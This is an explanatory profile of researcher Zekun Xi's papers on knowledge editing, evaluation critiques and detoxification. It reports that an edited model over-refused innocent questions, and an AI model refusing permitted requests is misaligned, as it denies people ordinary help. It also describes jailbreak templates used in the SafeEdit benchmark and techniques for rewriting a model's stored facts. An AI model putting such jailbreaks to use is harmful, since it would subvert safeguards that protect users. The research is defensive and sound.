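# Zekun Xi: Career and Research on Knowledge Editing, Interpretability and Machine Writing

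## What the public record shows of Zekun Xi's career

Zekun Xi is a researcher at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, China, who works on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Xi has co-written papers on how to change individual facts in a language model, where the model stores them, and how to make a model less likely to give harmful answers. Since 2025, most of Xi's papers have been about programs that search the web or write long articles. Xi did some of this work with Tongyi Lab, an AI laboratory of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Nearly everything publicly known about Xi's career comes from the papers' dates, author lists and affiliations.

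### The ideas behind the papers

A large language model ("model" for short) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It stores what it learns in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The models in Xi's papers have billions of parameters. Most large language models are Transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Text passes through these layers as a series of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word.

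Inside a layer, attention comes first. It lets each position in the text draw on other positions. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formula as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Q, K and V (queries, keys and values) are matrices that the layer computes from the incoming vectors, and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ scores how relevant each position is to every other, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, which are used to take a weighted mix of the values. A layer runs several of these operations in parallel, called attention heads. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately, computing FFN(x) = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Geva and colleagues proposed that this block acts like a memory, with W₁ recognising patterns and W₂ supplying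 the associated content. Much of the editing research builds on that idea, though some researchers object that a neuron which responds to a fact does not necessarily store it.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It takes a lot of computing, and the model can lose abilities it had before. Knowledge editing aims to change a chosen fact or behaviour without retraining and leave the rest as it was. *OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as a function E that takes a model M and a piece of knowledge k and returns a new model M′, such that M′(k) ≠ M(k) while M′(k′) = M(k′) for every other piece of knowledge k′. Taken literally, these conditions would allow a new wrong answer. *EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes the missing requirement that the new model produce the specified target answer when given the edited prompt.

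Facts can also be stored outside the model. A knowledge graph stores them as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (USA, President, Biden). You update a fact by replacing its triple, and putting the old triple back restores the original graph exactly. The *Comprehensive Study* contrasts this with editing a model, where facts are spread over many parameters and layers, and attempts to undo an edit fail to restore the original. Retrieval-augmented generation also avoids changing the model's parameters. The model writes from documents that a search has just fetched, but irrelevant passages in them can mislead it.

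### The group in Hangzhou

Most of Xi's papers come from ZJUNLP, a Zhejiang University group that works on knowledge graphs and language technologies. Huajun Chen, a full professor of computer science, is listed first on the group's team page. Chen directs the university's joint research centre with Alibaba and Ant Group, and was the leading founder of OpenKG, an open community for Chinese knowledge graphs. Ningyu Zhang, an associate professor in the College of Software, leads the group's work on knowledge graphs and language processing, according to a short biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks.

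A newer Zhejiang University form describing the research teams of its AI college, *人工智能学院科研团队情况介绍表*, lists Shumin Deng as ZJUNLP's head within that college. Deng was a research fellow at the National University of Singapore from October 2022 to January 2026, which is relevant to the affiliations on Xi's latest paper, discussed below. The university also counts EasyEdit, an editing toolkit that Xi helped write, among the group's representative projects.

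### From knowledge graphs to writing systems

The earliest work listed for Xi in bibliographies is *LambdaKG* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022), a software library meant to make it easier to turn the entries of a knowledge graph into vectors, so that a program can compute which missing facts are likely to be true. Older methods learned the vectors from the graph's triples alone. LambdaKG also gives a language model each entity's written description and immediate neighbours in the graph.

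The library covers two families of methods. Discrimination-based methods score candidate answers, some by taking the cosine between one vector for the subject and relation and another for the candidate object. Generation-based methods have the model write out the missing object piece by piece. The library's most accurate method put the right answer first 52.5% of the time on WN18RR, a standard test of filling in missing links, and 28.0% of the time on another, FB15k-237. In film recommendation, entity vectors from the library raised the share of correct first guesses to 37.3%, from 34.4% for BERT4Rec, an established system. A comparison with ChatGPT used only 224 questions, one for each relation in the test set, which is too few to rank the systems with any confidence.

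It is hard to say how much of this was Xi's work, or when Xi did it. The first preprint appeared in October 2022 under the name PromptKG and does not list Xi as an author. Neither does a later version with eleven authors, which already includes the ChatGPT tests. Xi is the fourth of five authors on the version published in 2023, and Xi's author page in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers, lists it under that year. The preprint's 2022 date is therefore not evidence that Xi began publishing that year. The earliest securely dated paper with Xi's name is the first version of EasyEdit, from August 2023.

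By then the research had moved from facts in a graph to facts in a model. EasyEdit put a range of editing methods into one toolkit. The *Comprehensive Study* added a survey and a benchmark in January 2024, and two more papers that spring dealt with making models less toxic and with knowledge circuits, small sets of connected parts that together produce a given fact. In September 2024 OneEdit returned to the graph, using it as a record for checking edits to a model. The same year Xi wrote a short conference paper with Runnan Fang and Shuofei Qiao on guidelines for agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out actions.

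Xi's work then turned mainly to agents and writing. In January 2025, *OmniThink* (Xi, Yin et al., 2025) presented a system for writing long articles. It lists Xi under both Zhejiang University and Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. WebWalker, a test of how well models navigate websites, appeared the same month. SynWorld, on letting agents practise in invented scenarios, followed in April, and WebDancer, on agents that look for information online, in May. Xi's link to Alibaba predates these papers. Yong Jiang, Pengjun Xie and Fei Huang, all listed under Tongyi Lab in *OmniThink*, had co-authored the *Comprehensive Study* a year earlier.

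The latest paper, on a writing assistant for specialist fields called KnowPilot, came out at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence and as a preprint in April 2026. *KnowPilot* (Xi, Nie and colleagues, 2026) lists Zhejiang University and the National University of Singapore as its institutions and does not mention Alibaba. The Singapore affiliation is Deng's, as on earlier papers, so it does not suggest that Xi moved there. The evidence best supports Zhejiang University as the place Xi was working in early 2026. It is less clear whether the Tongyi role had ended, since researchers often name only the institution behind a particular paper.

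### How much of the work was Xi's

Zekun Xi's page on CSAuthors, an online bibliography, lists 14 entries up to 2026. KnowPilot appears twice, so there are 13 distinct works. Most of the author positions below come from Xi's record in dblp, the standard computer science bibliography.

| First public date | Work | Xi's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 (Xi named in 2023) | LambdaKG | 4th of 5 |
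| August 2023 | EasyEdit | 7th of 11, later 4th of 14 |
| January 2024 | Comprehensive Study | 7th of 22 |
| March 2024 | Detoxifying Large Language Models | 4th of 10 |
| May 2024 | Knowledge Circuits | 3rd of 7 |
| September 2024 | OneEdit | 2nd of 14 |
| 2024 | Refining Guideline Knowledge | 3rd of 3 |
| January 2025 | WebWalker | 5th of 11 |
| January 2025 | OmniThink | 1st of 10 |
| April 2025 | SynWorld | 6th of 11 |
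| May 2025 | WebDancer | 8th of 12 |
| August 2025 | Chain-of-Alpha (same person not certain) | 2nd of 5 |
| 2026 | KnowPilot | 1st, equal with two others |

In this field, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it. The order of the names in between is much less informative. On that reading, Xi led OmniThink, shared the lead on KnowPilot with Yichen Nie and Ziyan Jiang, and had a large part in OneEdit, where only the group's leader, Ningyu Zhang, is listed before Xi. Xi was one of many contributors to the web agents. On EasyEdit, Xi moved from seventh to fourth author between the first preprint and the version published in 2024, probably because Xi did more work on the toolkit in the meantime, though the paper gives no reason for the new order.

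The *Comprehensive Study* includes a contribution statement, which credits Yunzhi Yao and Xi with drafting sections 4 and 5, and Xi with helping to build the benchmark and run the experiments. Those two sections report the paper's measurements, which are the comparison of editing methods, the checks for damage to a model's general abilities, and the analysis of whether researchers can locate a fact inside a model. Xi's documented contribution is therefore on the experimental side. Five other people are marked as equal contributors and Xi is not, which is a reason not to treat the study as mainly Xi's.

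Xi's co-authors form two overlapping groups. Ningyu Zhang is on eight of the twelve works that dblp had recorded by November 2025, and Huajun Chen is on seven. Yunzhi Yao, Mengru Wang, Ziwen Xu and Shumin Deng appear repeatedly on the editing papers. Runnan Fang and Jialong Wu appear repeatedly on the agent papers, as do Jiang, Xie and Huang from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. OmniThink and SynWorld list Zhang and Chen alongside the Alibaba researchers.

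### A trading paper under the same name

Chain-of-Alpha has no author in common with any of the other twelve works except Xi. Cao, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Alpha*, use a language model to look for "alpha factors", formulas over share prices and trading volumes that predict returns beyond what the movement of the whole market explains. The model proposes a formula, and the system runs it on historical data and scores it on four counts:

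- the rank correlation between the formula's values and later returns;
- the steadiness of that correlation, as its mean divided by its standard deviation over time;
- the amount of buying and selling the formula would cause, where less is better;
- its difference from formulas already accepted, as one minus the highest correlation with any of them.

Formulas that clear set thresholds go into a pool that is shown to the model when it makes its next proposal. Failures go into another pool, as examples to avoid. A separate chain of prompts revises each starting formula based on its test results, and drops it if a fixed number of attempts produces nothing usable. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on mainland Chinese shares.

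The paper is probably by the same Zekun Xi. It gives Xi's affiliation as Zhejiang University, which fits. Both bibliographies list it with Xi's other work, but this is weak evidence, because bibliographies match papers to people largely by name and can merge two people who share one. The method resembles that of OmniThink, in which a model also alternates between producing material and reflecting on what it has gathered, but such loops were common by 2025. Xi's co-authors on the paper come from the University of Illinois, Beihang University in Beijing and a company, SCITIX, none of which appears elsewhere in Xi's known affiliations. The uncertainty does not affect any finding about Xi's work on knowledge editing or writing, and the paper is best left out of any account of Xi's main line of research.

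### What remains unknown

ZJUNLP's team page does not list Xi among its students, but this is weak evidence that Xi is not a member. The page's newest milestone dates from June 2023, and it also omits Mengru Wang, the first author of the group's detoxification paper. The profile *Xi Ze Kun* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face suggests that Xi does belong to the group. It lists membership of both ZJUNLP and OpenKG, and its owner published the online demonstration of OmniThink. The profile has no biography, and no Google Scholar or OpenReview profile for Xi was found. The code for EasyEdit and OneEdit is in ZJUNLP's shared GitHub account.

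Xi's degree, dates of study and terms of employment or affiliation at Tongyi Lab are unknown. The Tongyi role could have been an internship, a job or a joint research arrangement. Runnan Fang has the same two affiliations in OmniThink and is listed as a master's student on the group's team page, so students could evidently hold such a position. An internship is therefore plausible for Xi, but not confirmed.

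There is also no known interview, essay or personal statement in which Xi discusses AI safety, but the joint papers take positions on it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, expect that responsible models will need knowledge editing combined with stronger security, more openness and better accountability systems. That paper has 22 authors, and nothing shows how far Xi shares this view.

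## Comparing ways to edit a model's knowledge

Before EasyEdit, most ways of editing a model came with their own code and task set-up, which made them hard to compare. Xi's papers on the subject compare many of them on the same tests. The results depend heavily on what a test counts as success, and another group later showed that the usual tests had been too lenient.

### Three families of method

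The simplest methods leave the model's weights unchanged and store the new fact elsewhere. ICE puts the words "Imagine that", followed by the fact, before the question. IKE adds examples to the prompt, some of which show the model when to keep its old answer. SERAC stores the edits and trains a classifier to detect whether a question concerns one of them. If it does, a separate, smaller model answers.

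Another family adds trained parameters to the model. T-Patcher adds one neuron for each error it corrects. GRACE keeps a "codebook" of vectors and swaps one into a layer when the text resembles an edited prompt. AdaLoRA trains small matrices alongside the frozen weights. The boundaries between families are not firm. For example, Wang and colleagues group GRACE with SERAC as "memory-based".

The remaining methods change existing weights. The simplest is to fine-tune a single layer. MEND trains a second network that turns the fine-tuning signal into a more targeted weight change, while ROME and MEMIT calculate the change from a formula. On LLaMA-7B, MEND made ten edits in about 6 seconds and ROME took 188 seconds, but unlike ROME, MEND has to be trained first.

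An edit might make a model name Joe Biden as the president of the United States. Reliability is the share of such edits after which the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt. Generalization measures the same thing with a reworded prompt, such as "The leader of the United States is". Locality is the share of unrelated answers that stay the same. Portability measures whether the model can reason from the new fact, for example by naming the new First Lady. Some papers also measure fluency, which scores the variety of word pairs and triples in the output and falls when a model repeats itself.

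### How ROME changes a weight matrix

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is a standard point of comparison in this research. Meng, Bau and colleagues at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

They first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and added noise to the vectors for the subject's name so that the right answer became less likely. They then repeated the noisy run with one internal vector restored to its clean value. Over 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Feed-forward blocks accounted for much more of the effect at that position than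 attention did.

ROME therefore edits one feed-forward block in the middle layers. It treats the block's second matrix, W, as a memory that maps a key to a value. The key k\* represents the subject, and ROME computes it by averaging the block's internal activity at the end of the subject's name over several random lead-ins. The value v\* represents the new fact. To find it, ROME searches for an output of the block that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "[subject] is a". It then replaces W with

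W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

C is a matrix that describes which keys are common in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Of all the matrices for which W′k\* = v\*, this one disturbs the existing key–value pairs least, measured by squared error.

The edit that disturbs other outputs least can still change some of them, as an invented example with two-number vectors shows. Let C be the identity matrix, k\* = (1, 0), Wk\* = (2, 1) and v\* = (2, 3). Then Λ = (0, 2), and the edit shifts the output for any key by (0, 2) times that key's first entry. The output for k\* becomes the target, (2, 3). The key (0, 1) has no overlap with k\*, so its output stays the same, but the output for (0.6, 0.8) also shifts, by (0, 1.2). With a realistic C, the overlap is k\*ᵀC⁻¹k instead of an ordinary dot product, and the edit still changes the outputs for overlapping keys.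 Other facts about the same subject are especially likely to be affected, because k\* encodes the subject and not the relation.

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the idea to thousands of facts with MEMIT. As Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, showed, the two methods pursue the same objective, but ROME forces the new output to be exact and MEMIT only minimises the squared error. That gives a formula for a whole batch:

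Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here Δ is the change to the matrix, K₁ holds the new keys, R holds the gaps between the wanted and current outputs, and C₀ stands for the old keys. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. When the same researchers applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, GPT-J gave the new answer 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

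### EasyEdit

EasyEdit splits an experiment into interchangeable parts. The Editor takes the prompt and the desired answer, the Method changes the model, and the Evaluate module scores the model before and after the edit. All methods share one function, `apply_to_model`, so a user can switch from one editing method to another, such as from ROME to MEND, without rewriting the experiment. A Trainer handles methods that need training before they can make edits. The toolkit works with several families of open models, including GPT-J, LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen, and can apply edits singly, in batches or in sequence.

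Wang and colleagues tested eight methods on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with ZsRE, a set of factual questions. The scores are percentages rounded to one decimal place.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L (fine-tuning one layer) | 56.9 | 52.0 | 96.3 | 51.0 |
| SERAC | 99.5 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 57.8 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 69.2 | 67.6 |
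| MEND | 94.2 | 90.3 | 97.0 | 57.0 |
| KN (changes selected neurons) | 29.0 | 28.4 | 65.4 | 37.2 |
| ROME | 92.5 | 87.0 | 99.6 | 57.5 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 86.0 | 99.5 | 60.6 |
| GRACE | 99.2 | 0.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 |

IKE never failed on the edited prompt, but its added text changed almost a third of the unrelated answers. GRACE left unrelated answers alone but barely responded to rewordings of the edited prompt. Its generalization score, 0.43 before rounding, may be a fraction (43%) in a column of percentages. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports 31.9% under the usual scoring, with the same toolkit and the chat version of LLaMA-2. Even 43% would be a poor result. No method scored above 68% on portability, so a model that repeated a new fact often could not use it.

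Wang and colleagues concluded that knowledge editing beats fine-tuning on reliability and generalization. However, they compared it with FT-L, which turned out to be an unusually weak form of fine-tuning.

### The *Comprehensive Study* and KnowEdit

For the *Comprehensive Study*, Zhang and colleagues assembled a benchmark called KnowEdit from six existing datasets. One contains facts added to the Wikidata knowledge graph after July 2022 and tests whether a method can insert knowledge that an older model lacks. Four test changes to what a model already produces, using the ZsRE questions, deliberately false facts about popular subjects, invented sentences in machine-written biographies, and opinions on a topic (ConvSent). The last, Sanitation, tests erasure by checking whether the model answers "I don't know" when asked for a piece of private information. It has only 80 test items, while each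 of the others has at least 800.

The experiments, which Xi helped run and write up, used the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B. "Edit success" here combines reliability and generalization. In November 2024 the group revised the main table after fixing bugs in EasyEdit's versions of ROME and MEMIT and improving AdaLoRA. The corrected percentages for recent facts and for erasure are:

| Method | Recent facts: success | Portability | Locality | Sanitation: success | Locality |
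|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 98.68 | 63.52 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| ICE | 60.74 | 36.93 | 33.34 | 72.50 | 56.58 |
| AdaLoRA | 100.00 | 64.69 | 56.42 | 2.50 | 65.50 |
| MEND | 95.75 | 55.88 | 94.76 | 0.00 | 5.29 |
| ROME | 97.18 | 55.25 | 54.77 | 85.00 | 50.31 |
| MEMIT | 97.05 | 56.37 | 52.15 | 48.75 | 67.47 |
| FT-L | 55.75 | 40.86 | 43.70 | 0.00 | 14.78 |
| FT-M | 100.00 | 65.44 | 64.33 | 75.00 | 47.07 |

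FT-L and FT-M fine-tune the same layer of the model. FT-L uses a single prediction to raise the probability of all the answer's words at once, while FT-M applies the ordinary training objective to those words. This change raised success on recent facts from 56% to 100%, and Zhang and colleagues judged FT-M the best method overall. The earlier claim that editing beats fine-tuning is therefore not true of a sensibly designed fine-tuning baseline.

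ROME's locality on ZsRE also fell, from 99.63% in the EasyEdit paper to 53.67% here. The most likely reason is that the test was harder. Zhang and colleagues replaced the original unrelated questions with new ones, and their definition of locality includes other facts about the edited subject, which ROME's formula would be expected to change unintentionally.

Erasing information was harder than adding it. After editing with ROME, the model withheld 85% of the private answers but still gave only half of the answers it should have kept. (The paper's text still has the older figure of 90%.) Changing opinions also went badly, with no method scoring above 63% on ConvSent.

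To look for wider damage, the researchers made five edits in a row and ran six general tests. Most scores hardly changed, but FT-L reduced the model's score on the TriviaQA quiz from 45.39 to 34.60. The MMLU test could not have revealed much, because the unedited model scored only 6.87% on this multiple-choice exam, where guessing would give about 25%. Five edits are also very few, and when the researchers mixed three datasets and made up to 1,000 successive edits with FT-L, ROME and AdaLoRA, every measure dropped sharply by the end, although AdaLoRA stayed fairly stable for about 100 edits.

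Zhang and colleagues also questioned the idea of locating a fact before editing it. They applied ROME's tracing method to the Japanese pop group SMAP. It traced a fact about where the group formed, a question that followed from that fact, and an unrelated fact about the group to roughly the same layers. The method seemed to find where the model processes the subject rather than where it stores a particular fact. If so, ROME can still work, but its success is poor evidence about where facts are stored.

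### OneEdit

In OneEdit, Zhang and colleagues pair the edited model with a knowledge graph that records the knowledge the model should currently contain. The Interpreter, a small language model, classifies each user message as a question or a request for a change, and turns each requested change into a triple. The Controller compares the triple with the graph, and the Editor then uses EasyEdit to change the model.

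OneEdit saves the weight change from every edit. If the graph already has a different object for the same subject and relation, such as a previous president, OneEdit subtracts the old edit's weight change before making the new edit. For relations that work in both directions, it also adds the reverse fact. For example, if an edit gives Ivana Trump a new husband, it conflicts with an older triple that has her as Donald Trump's wife, so the Controller replaces both directions together. Finally, OneEdit adds related triples from the graph, so that changing the president can also change the First Lady.

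Zhang and colleagues say that subtraction removes an earlier edit perfectly. This is true for the most recent edit, but not always for older ones. In the two-number example above, suppose a later edit sets the output for the key (0.6, 0.8). ROME would calculate that edit with the accidental shift of (0, 1.2) already in place. Subtracting the first edit would then make the later edit's output wrong by (0, −1.2).

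The tests used GPT-J-6B and Qwen2-7B, with deliberately false facts about American politicians and academics. On the politician facts, Qwen2-7B edited with MEMIT alone answered 66.5% of reversed questions and 40.2% of questions that needed one step of reasoning. When MEMIT was used within OneEdit, these figures rose to 92.3% and 76.3%, while reliability fell from 97.2% to 95.5%. Much of the gain came from writing the reversed and related facts into the model directly. The gain therefore shows that the graph supplied the right facts, but it is little evidence about whether the model can reason from an edit.

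In another test, three users in turn changed the same fact to different values. MEMIT alone left 32.8% of GPT-J's unrelated answers intact, while MEMIT within OneEdit left 98.3% intact. OneEdit was less reliable, however, scoring 83.2% compared with 98.7% for MEMIT alone. Zhang and colleagues also report a large time saving, as OneEdit took 10 seconds and three MEMIT edits took 26. But they timed only one new edit for OneEdit, so the saving applies when the system has already stored the value a user wants. They call OneEdit a prototype and describe its protection against malicious edits as rudimentary.

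### The objection to the usual tests

Yang and colleagues argue that much of the success reported for knowledge editing comes from the way researchers score it. They mainly criticize "teacher forcing", in which the test supplies the correct earlier words of the answer at every step. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model begins with some other name, the test still supplies "Horacio" and gives the model credit for "Coppola". The test also cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything the model would have added.

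Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and used each method to correct questions that a model had got wrong. In their stricter test, the model writes its own answer and stops by itself, and GPT-4o-mini judges whether the answer is right. Average success for single edits on the chat version of LLaMA-2 was 38.5%, compared with the 96.8% they give for earlier reports. Average success on the familiar ZsRE questions also fell, from 95.6% to 43.8%, when only the scoring changed, so the harder questions were not the main cause of the gap.

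This table shows percent reliability on QAEdit for the same LLaMA-2 model. WISE keeps its edits in an added memory, and "ROME" here means a corrected variant of that method. The last column uses a smaller set of 1,000 questions.

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, stricter test | 1,000 successive edits, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 61.1 | 53.1 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 0.1 |
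| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 0.2 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Yang and colleagues also changed one part of the test at a time, using Llama-3-8B. Taking away the correct earlier words lowered scores less than letting the model decide when to stop. For ROME, with a bare question as the prompt, taking away the earlier words lowered the score only from 98.5% to 96.7%, while letting the model decide when to stop lowered it from 95.4% to 47.8%. Many edited models gave the right answer but then repeated it or added something false, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". A user would rightly count that as a failure, but it differs from not having learned the fact, and better control over stopping might fix some of it.

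It is unclear how much of this applies to KnowEdit. The *Comprehensive Study* describes the model as generating its own answers, but the EasyEdit project page describes teacher forcing as the toolkit's original scoring method. On 4 March 2025, EasyEdit's developers added the stricter test, thanked Wanli Yang, the critique's first author, and said that the test "better aligns with real-world requirements". A copy of the page with news up to March 2026 still shows the old LLaMA-2 scores.

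### Many edits in a row

The decline under successive edits is the more serious problem because it appears under both kinds of scoring. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, had already edited GPT-J one fact at a time, drawing on 2,000 facts. They found that both ROME and MEMIT increasingly damaged neighbouring facts, though GPT-J lost just over a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME.

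In the tests by Yang and colleagues, FT-M averaged 40.5% reliability across three models after 1,000 successive edits, while the other methods averaged under 3%. But FT-M's locality on LLaMA-2 was 7.2%, so the model had lost most of its unrelated knowledge. With GRACE, the model kept all of that knowledge but learned almost none of the new facts. Making all 1,000 edits in one batch helped MEMIT, but no method reached 30% in the batch tests.

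MEMIT's earlier success with 10,000 facts is compatible with this, because a single batch lets it balance all the new facts against one another, while each successive edit disturbs a matrix that previous edits have already changed. The *Comprehensive Study* adds that a calculation based on the original model no longer suits the altered one. AlphaEdit, which EasyEdit added in October 2024, tries to limit the damage by restricting each change to directions that the preserved keys do not use. In the two-number example, that would mean changing the matrix only in ways that leave the output for (0, 1) unchanged.

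UltraEdit, announced on the EasyEdit page in June 2025, instead updates its statistics about the model as edits accumulate. According to the announcement, it can make 20,000 edits to a 7-billion-parameter model in five minutes and remains stable over millions of edits. SimIE followed in October 2025 and reportedly restores the performance of older weight-changing methods over long series of edits. Both approaches address a plausible cause of the decline, but the announcements give speed and scale without success rates. Until they have results on the stricter test, they do not overturn the finding that weight editing breaks down well before 1,000 successive edits.

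## Looking inside models: toxic layers and knowledge circuits

In spring 2024, Xi co-wrote two papers on the inner workings of models. One uses editing to make models refuse harmful requests, and the other traces the path a fact takes through a model. Both depend on locating something in the network. The *Comprehensive Study* had already given a reason to be cautious about this, because ROME's tracing seemed to find the subject of a fact rather than the fact itself.

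### SafeEdit, a test for harmful answers

Developers usually detoxify a model, or make it less likely to give harmful answers, with further training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns from examples of good answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO) it learns from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Models trained in these ways can still fail against "jailbreaks", prompts that wrap a harmful question in something like a role-play. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, tried editing instead. (The first author is Mengru Wang. Peng Wang led the EasyEdit paper.)

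Their benchmark, SafeEdit, starts with 540 harmful questions written by GPT-4, 60 in each of nine categories: offensiveness, bias, physical harm, mental harm, illegal acts, ethics, privacy, pornography and politics. The researchers collected 48 jailbreak templates and inserted the questions into them. Each prompt comes with a safe answer from GPT-4 and an unsafe one from an older OpenAI model. The test set has 1,350 prompts.

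Defense success is the share of edits after which the model responds safely to the prompt used for the edit. Four defense generalization scores cover other harmful prompts:

- the same question without a jailbreak;
- the same question in a different jailbreak;
- a different question in the same jailbreak;
- a different question in a different jailbreak.

The team trained a classifier on hand-labelled answers to decide which responses are safe, and it is about 97% accurate. They also check for side effects by measuring the fluency of the responses, performance on the TriviaQA quiz, and the word overlap between the model's news summaries and reference summaries.

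### How DINM changes a layer

The paper's own editing method is DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), named after the monitoring of nerves during surgery. ROME needs a clear subject, such as "the Space Needle", and a jailbreak prompt several sentences long rarely has one. DINM instead compares whole answers, using a single example made up of a jailbreak prompt, a safe answer and an unsafe answer.

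1. DINM runs both answers through the model and measures the distance between their vectors after each layer, ‖h_safe − h_unsafe‖₂. It treats the layer with the largest distance as the "toxic layer".
2. It freezes everything except the second matrix of that layer's feed-forward block, the kind of matrix that ROME edits.
3. It adjusts this matrix in ten training steps to reduce the loss L = 0.1·Lₑ + L_c.

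The two parts of the loss are

Lₑ = −log P′(safe answer | X, S) and L_c = KL(P′(· | q, S) ‖ P(· | q, S)).

P and P′ are the probabilities that the original and edited models give to possible outputs. Lₑ falls as the safe answer becomes more likely. L_c protects ordinary answers by measuring the KL divergence between P and P′ on a harmless request q, which is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart. S is a short sentence that DINM adds after every user prompt, asking for a correct answer if the request is reasonable.

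It is doubtful whether step 1 finds toxicity. On Mistral-7B it picked the last layer, 32, for all 1,350 test prompts. On LLaMA-2 it picked layer 29 for 1,147 of them and a later layer for the rest. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so the distance between any two texts may grow with depth, whatever the texts are about. Running the same comparison on two harmless answers would show whether the choice of layer depends on harm or only on depth.

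### What one example achieved

The tests used LLaMA-2 7B Chat and Mistral-7B-v0.1. Of the other methods, FT-L and MEND also appear in EasyEdit. Ext-Sub trains one model on helpful instructions and one on toxic ones, then uses the difference between them to remove the toxic part. It does not edit prompt by prompt, so it has no score for the edited prompt. All columns except fluency are percentages or scores out of 100.

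| Model and method | Edited prompt | Other harmful prompts | Fluency | TriviaQA | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, unedited | 44.4 | 43.5 | 6.66 | 55.2 | 22.3 |
| FT-L | 97.7 | 68.1 | 6.44 | 55.7 | 22.4 |
| Ext-Sub | – | 58.9 | 4.14 | 55.4 | 23.6 |
| MEND | 92.9 | 62.5 | 5.80 | 55.3 | 22.4 |
| DINM | 96.0 | 86.7 | 5.28 | 53.4 | 20.2 |
| Mistral, unedited | 41.3 | 47.3 | 5.34 | 51.2 | 16.4 |
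| FT-L | 69.9 | 54.3 | 5.20 | 56.3 | 16.8 |
| Ext-Sub | – | 53.1 | 4.29 | 49.7 | 18.4 |
| MEND | 88.7 | 66.1 | 4.42 | 54.8 | 17.7 |
| DINM | 95.4 | 96.8 | 4.58 | 47.5 | 13.0 |

The column for other harmful prompts averages the four generalization scores. The published averages for FT-L are higher, at 74.0 and 57.4, apparently because they also include the score on the edited prompt.

DINM generalized best on both models, partly because of the added sentence S. Adding S without editing raised Mistral's average over all five safety scores from 46.1% to 71.6%, about halfway to DINM's 96.6%. The edit also contributed, since DINM without S still averaged 75.7% on other harmful prompts, compared with MEND's 66.1%.

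The side effects were clearest on Mistral, which refused to answer some innocent questions, such as which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, and often repeated the same sentence. The TriviaQA and summary scores in the table come from editing with one example. Two other examples left Mistral with 44.6% and 36.6% on TriviaQA, so the 47.5% above is the best of three. Removing the protective loss L_c made little difference, lowering the TriviaQA score by 1.5 points on Mistral and raising it by 1.4 on LLaMA-2.

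Wang and colleagues compared DINM with SFT and DPO on a separate set of prompts. On Mistral, DINM gave safe responses 97.1% of the time, compared with 93.7% for DPO and 87.5% for SFT. DPO reduced the TriviaQA score to 6.1%, while DINM left it at 42.9%. The LLaMA-2 result is less certain. The main table gives DINM 92.2%, but the appendix gives 88.2% as the average of three edits, and the weakest edit, at 84.3%, only matched DPO's 84.2%. Even that is impressive, because DINM uses one example and DPO needs a whole training set.

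### Suppression or removal?

The paper claims that SFT and DPO may only suppress a model's toxic parameters, while DINM changes them, making "permanent adjustments". The idea that DPO suppresses toxicity comes from earlier work by Lee and colleagues, whose method of analysis the paper follows.

Wang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise toxic online comments from the vectors in Mistral's last layer. They measured how closely the columns of the edited matrix pointed in the probe's direction and used this as a measure of the matrix's toxicity. Toxicity fell by 2.72% after DINM and hardly changed after SFT or DPO. The vectors entering the matrix moved considerably after SFT and DPO but not at all after DINM.

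That zero follows from DINM's design, which freezes everything that computes the matrix's input. The input would stay the same even if the edit made the model more harmful. The 2.72% is a real measurement, but it is small, and nothing shows that it caused the refusals. Also, the probe was trained on rude and abusive comments, but a dangerous answer can be polite, such as clear instructions for fraud.

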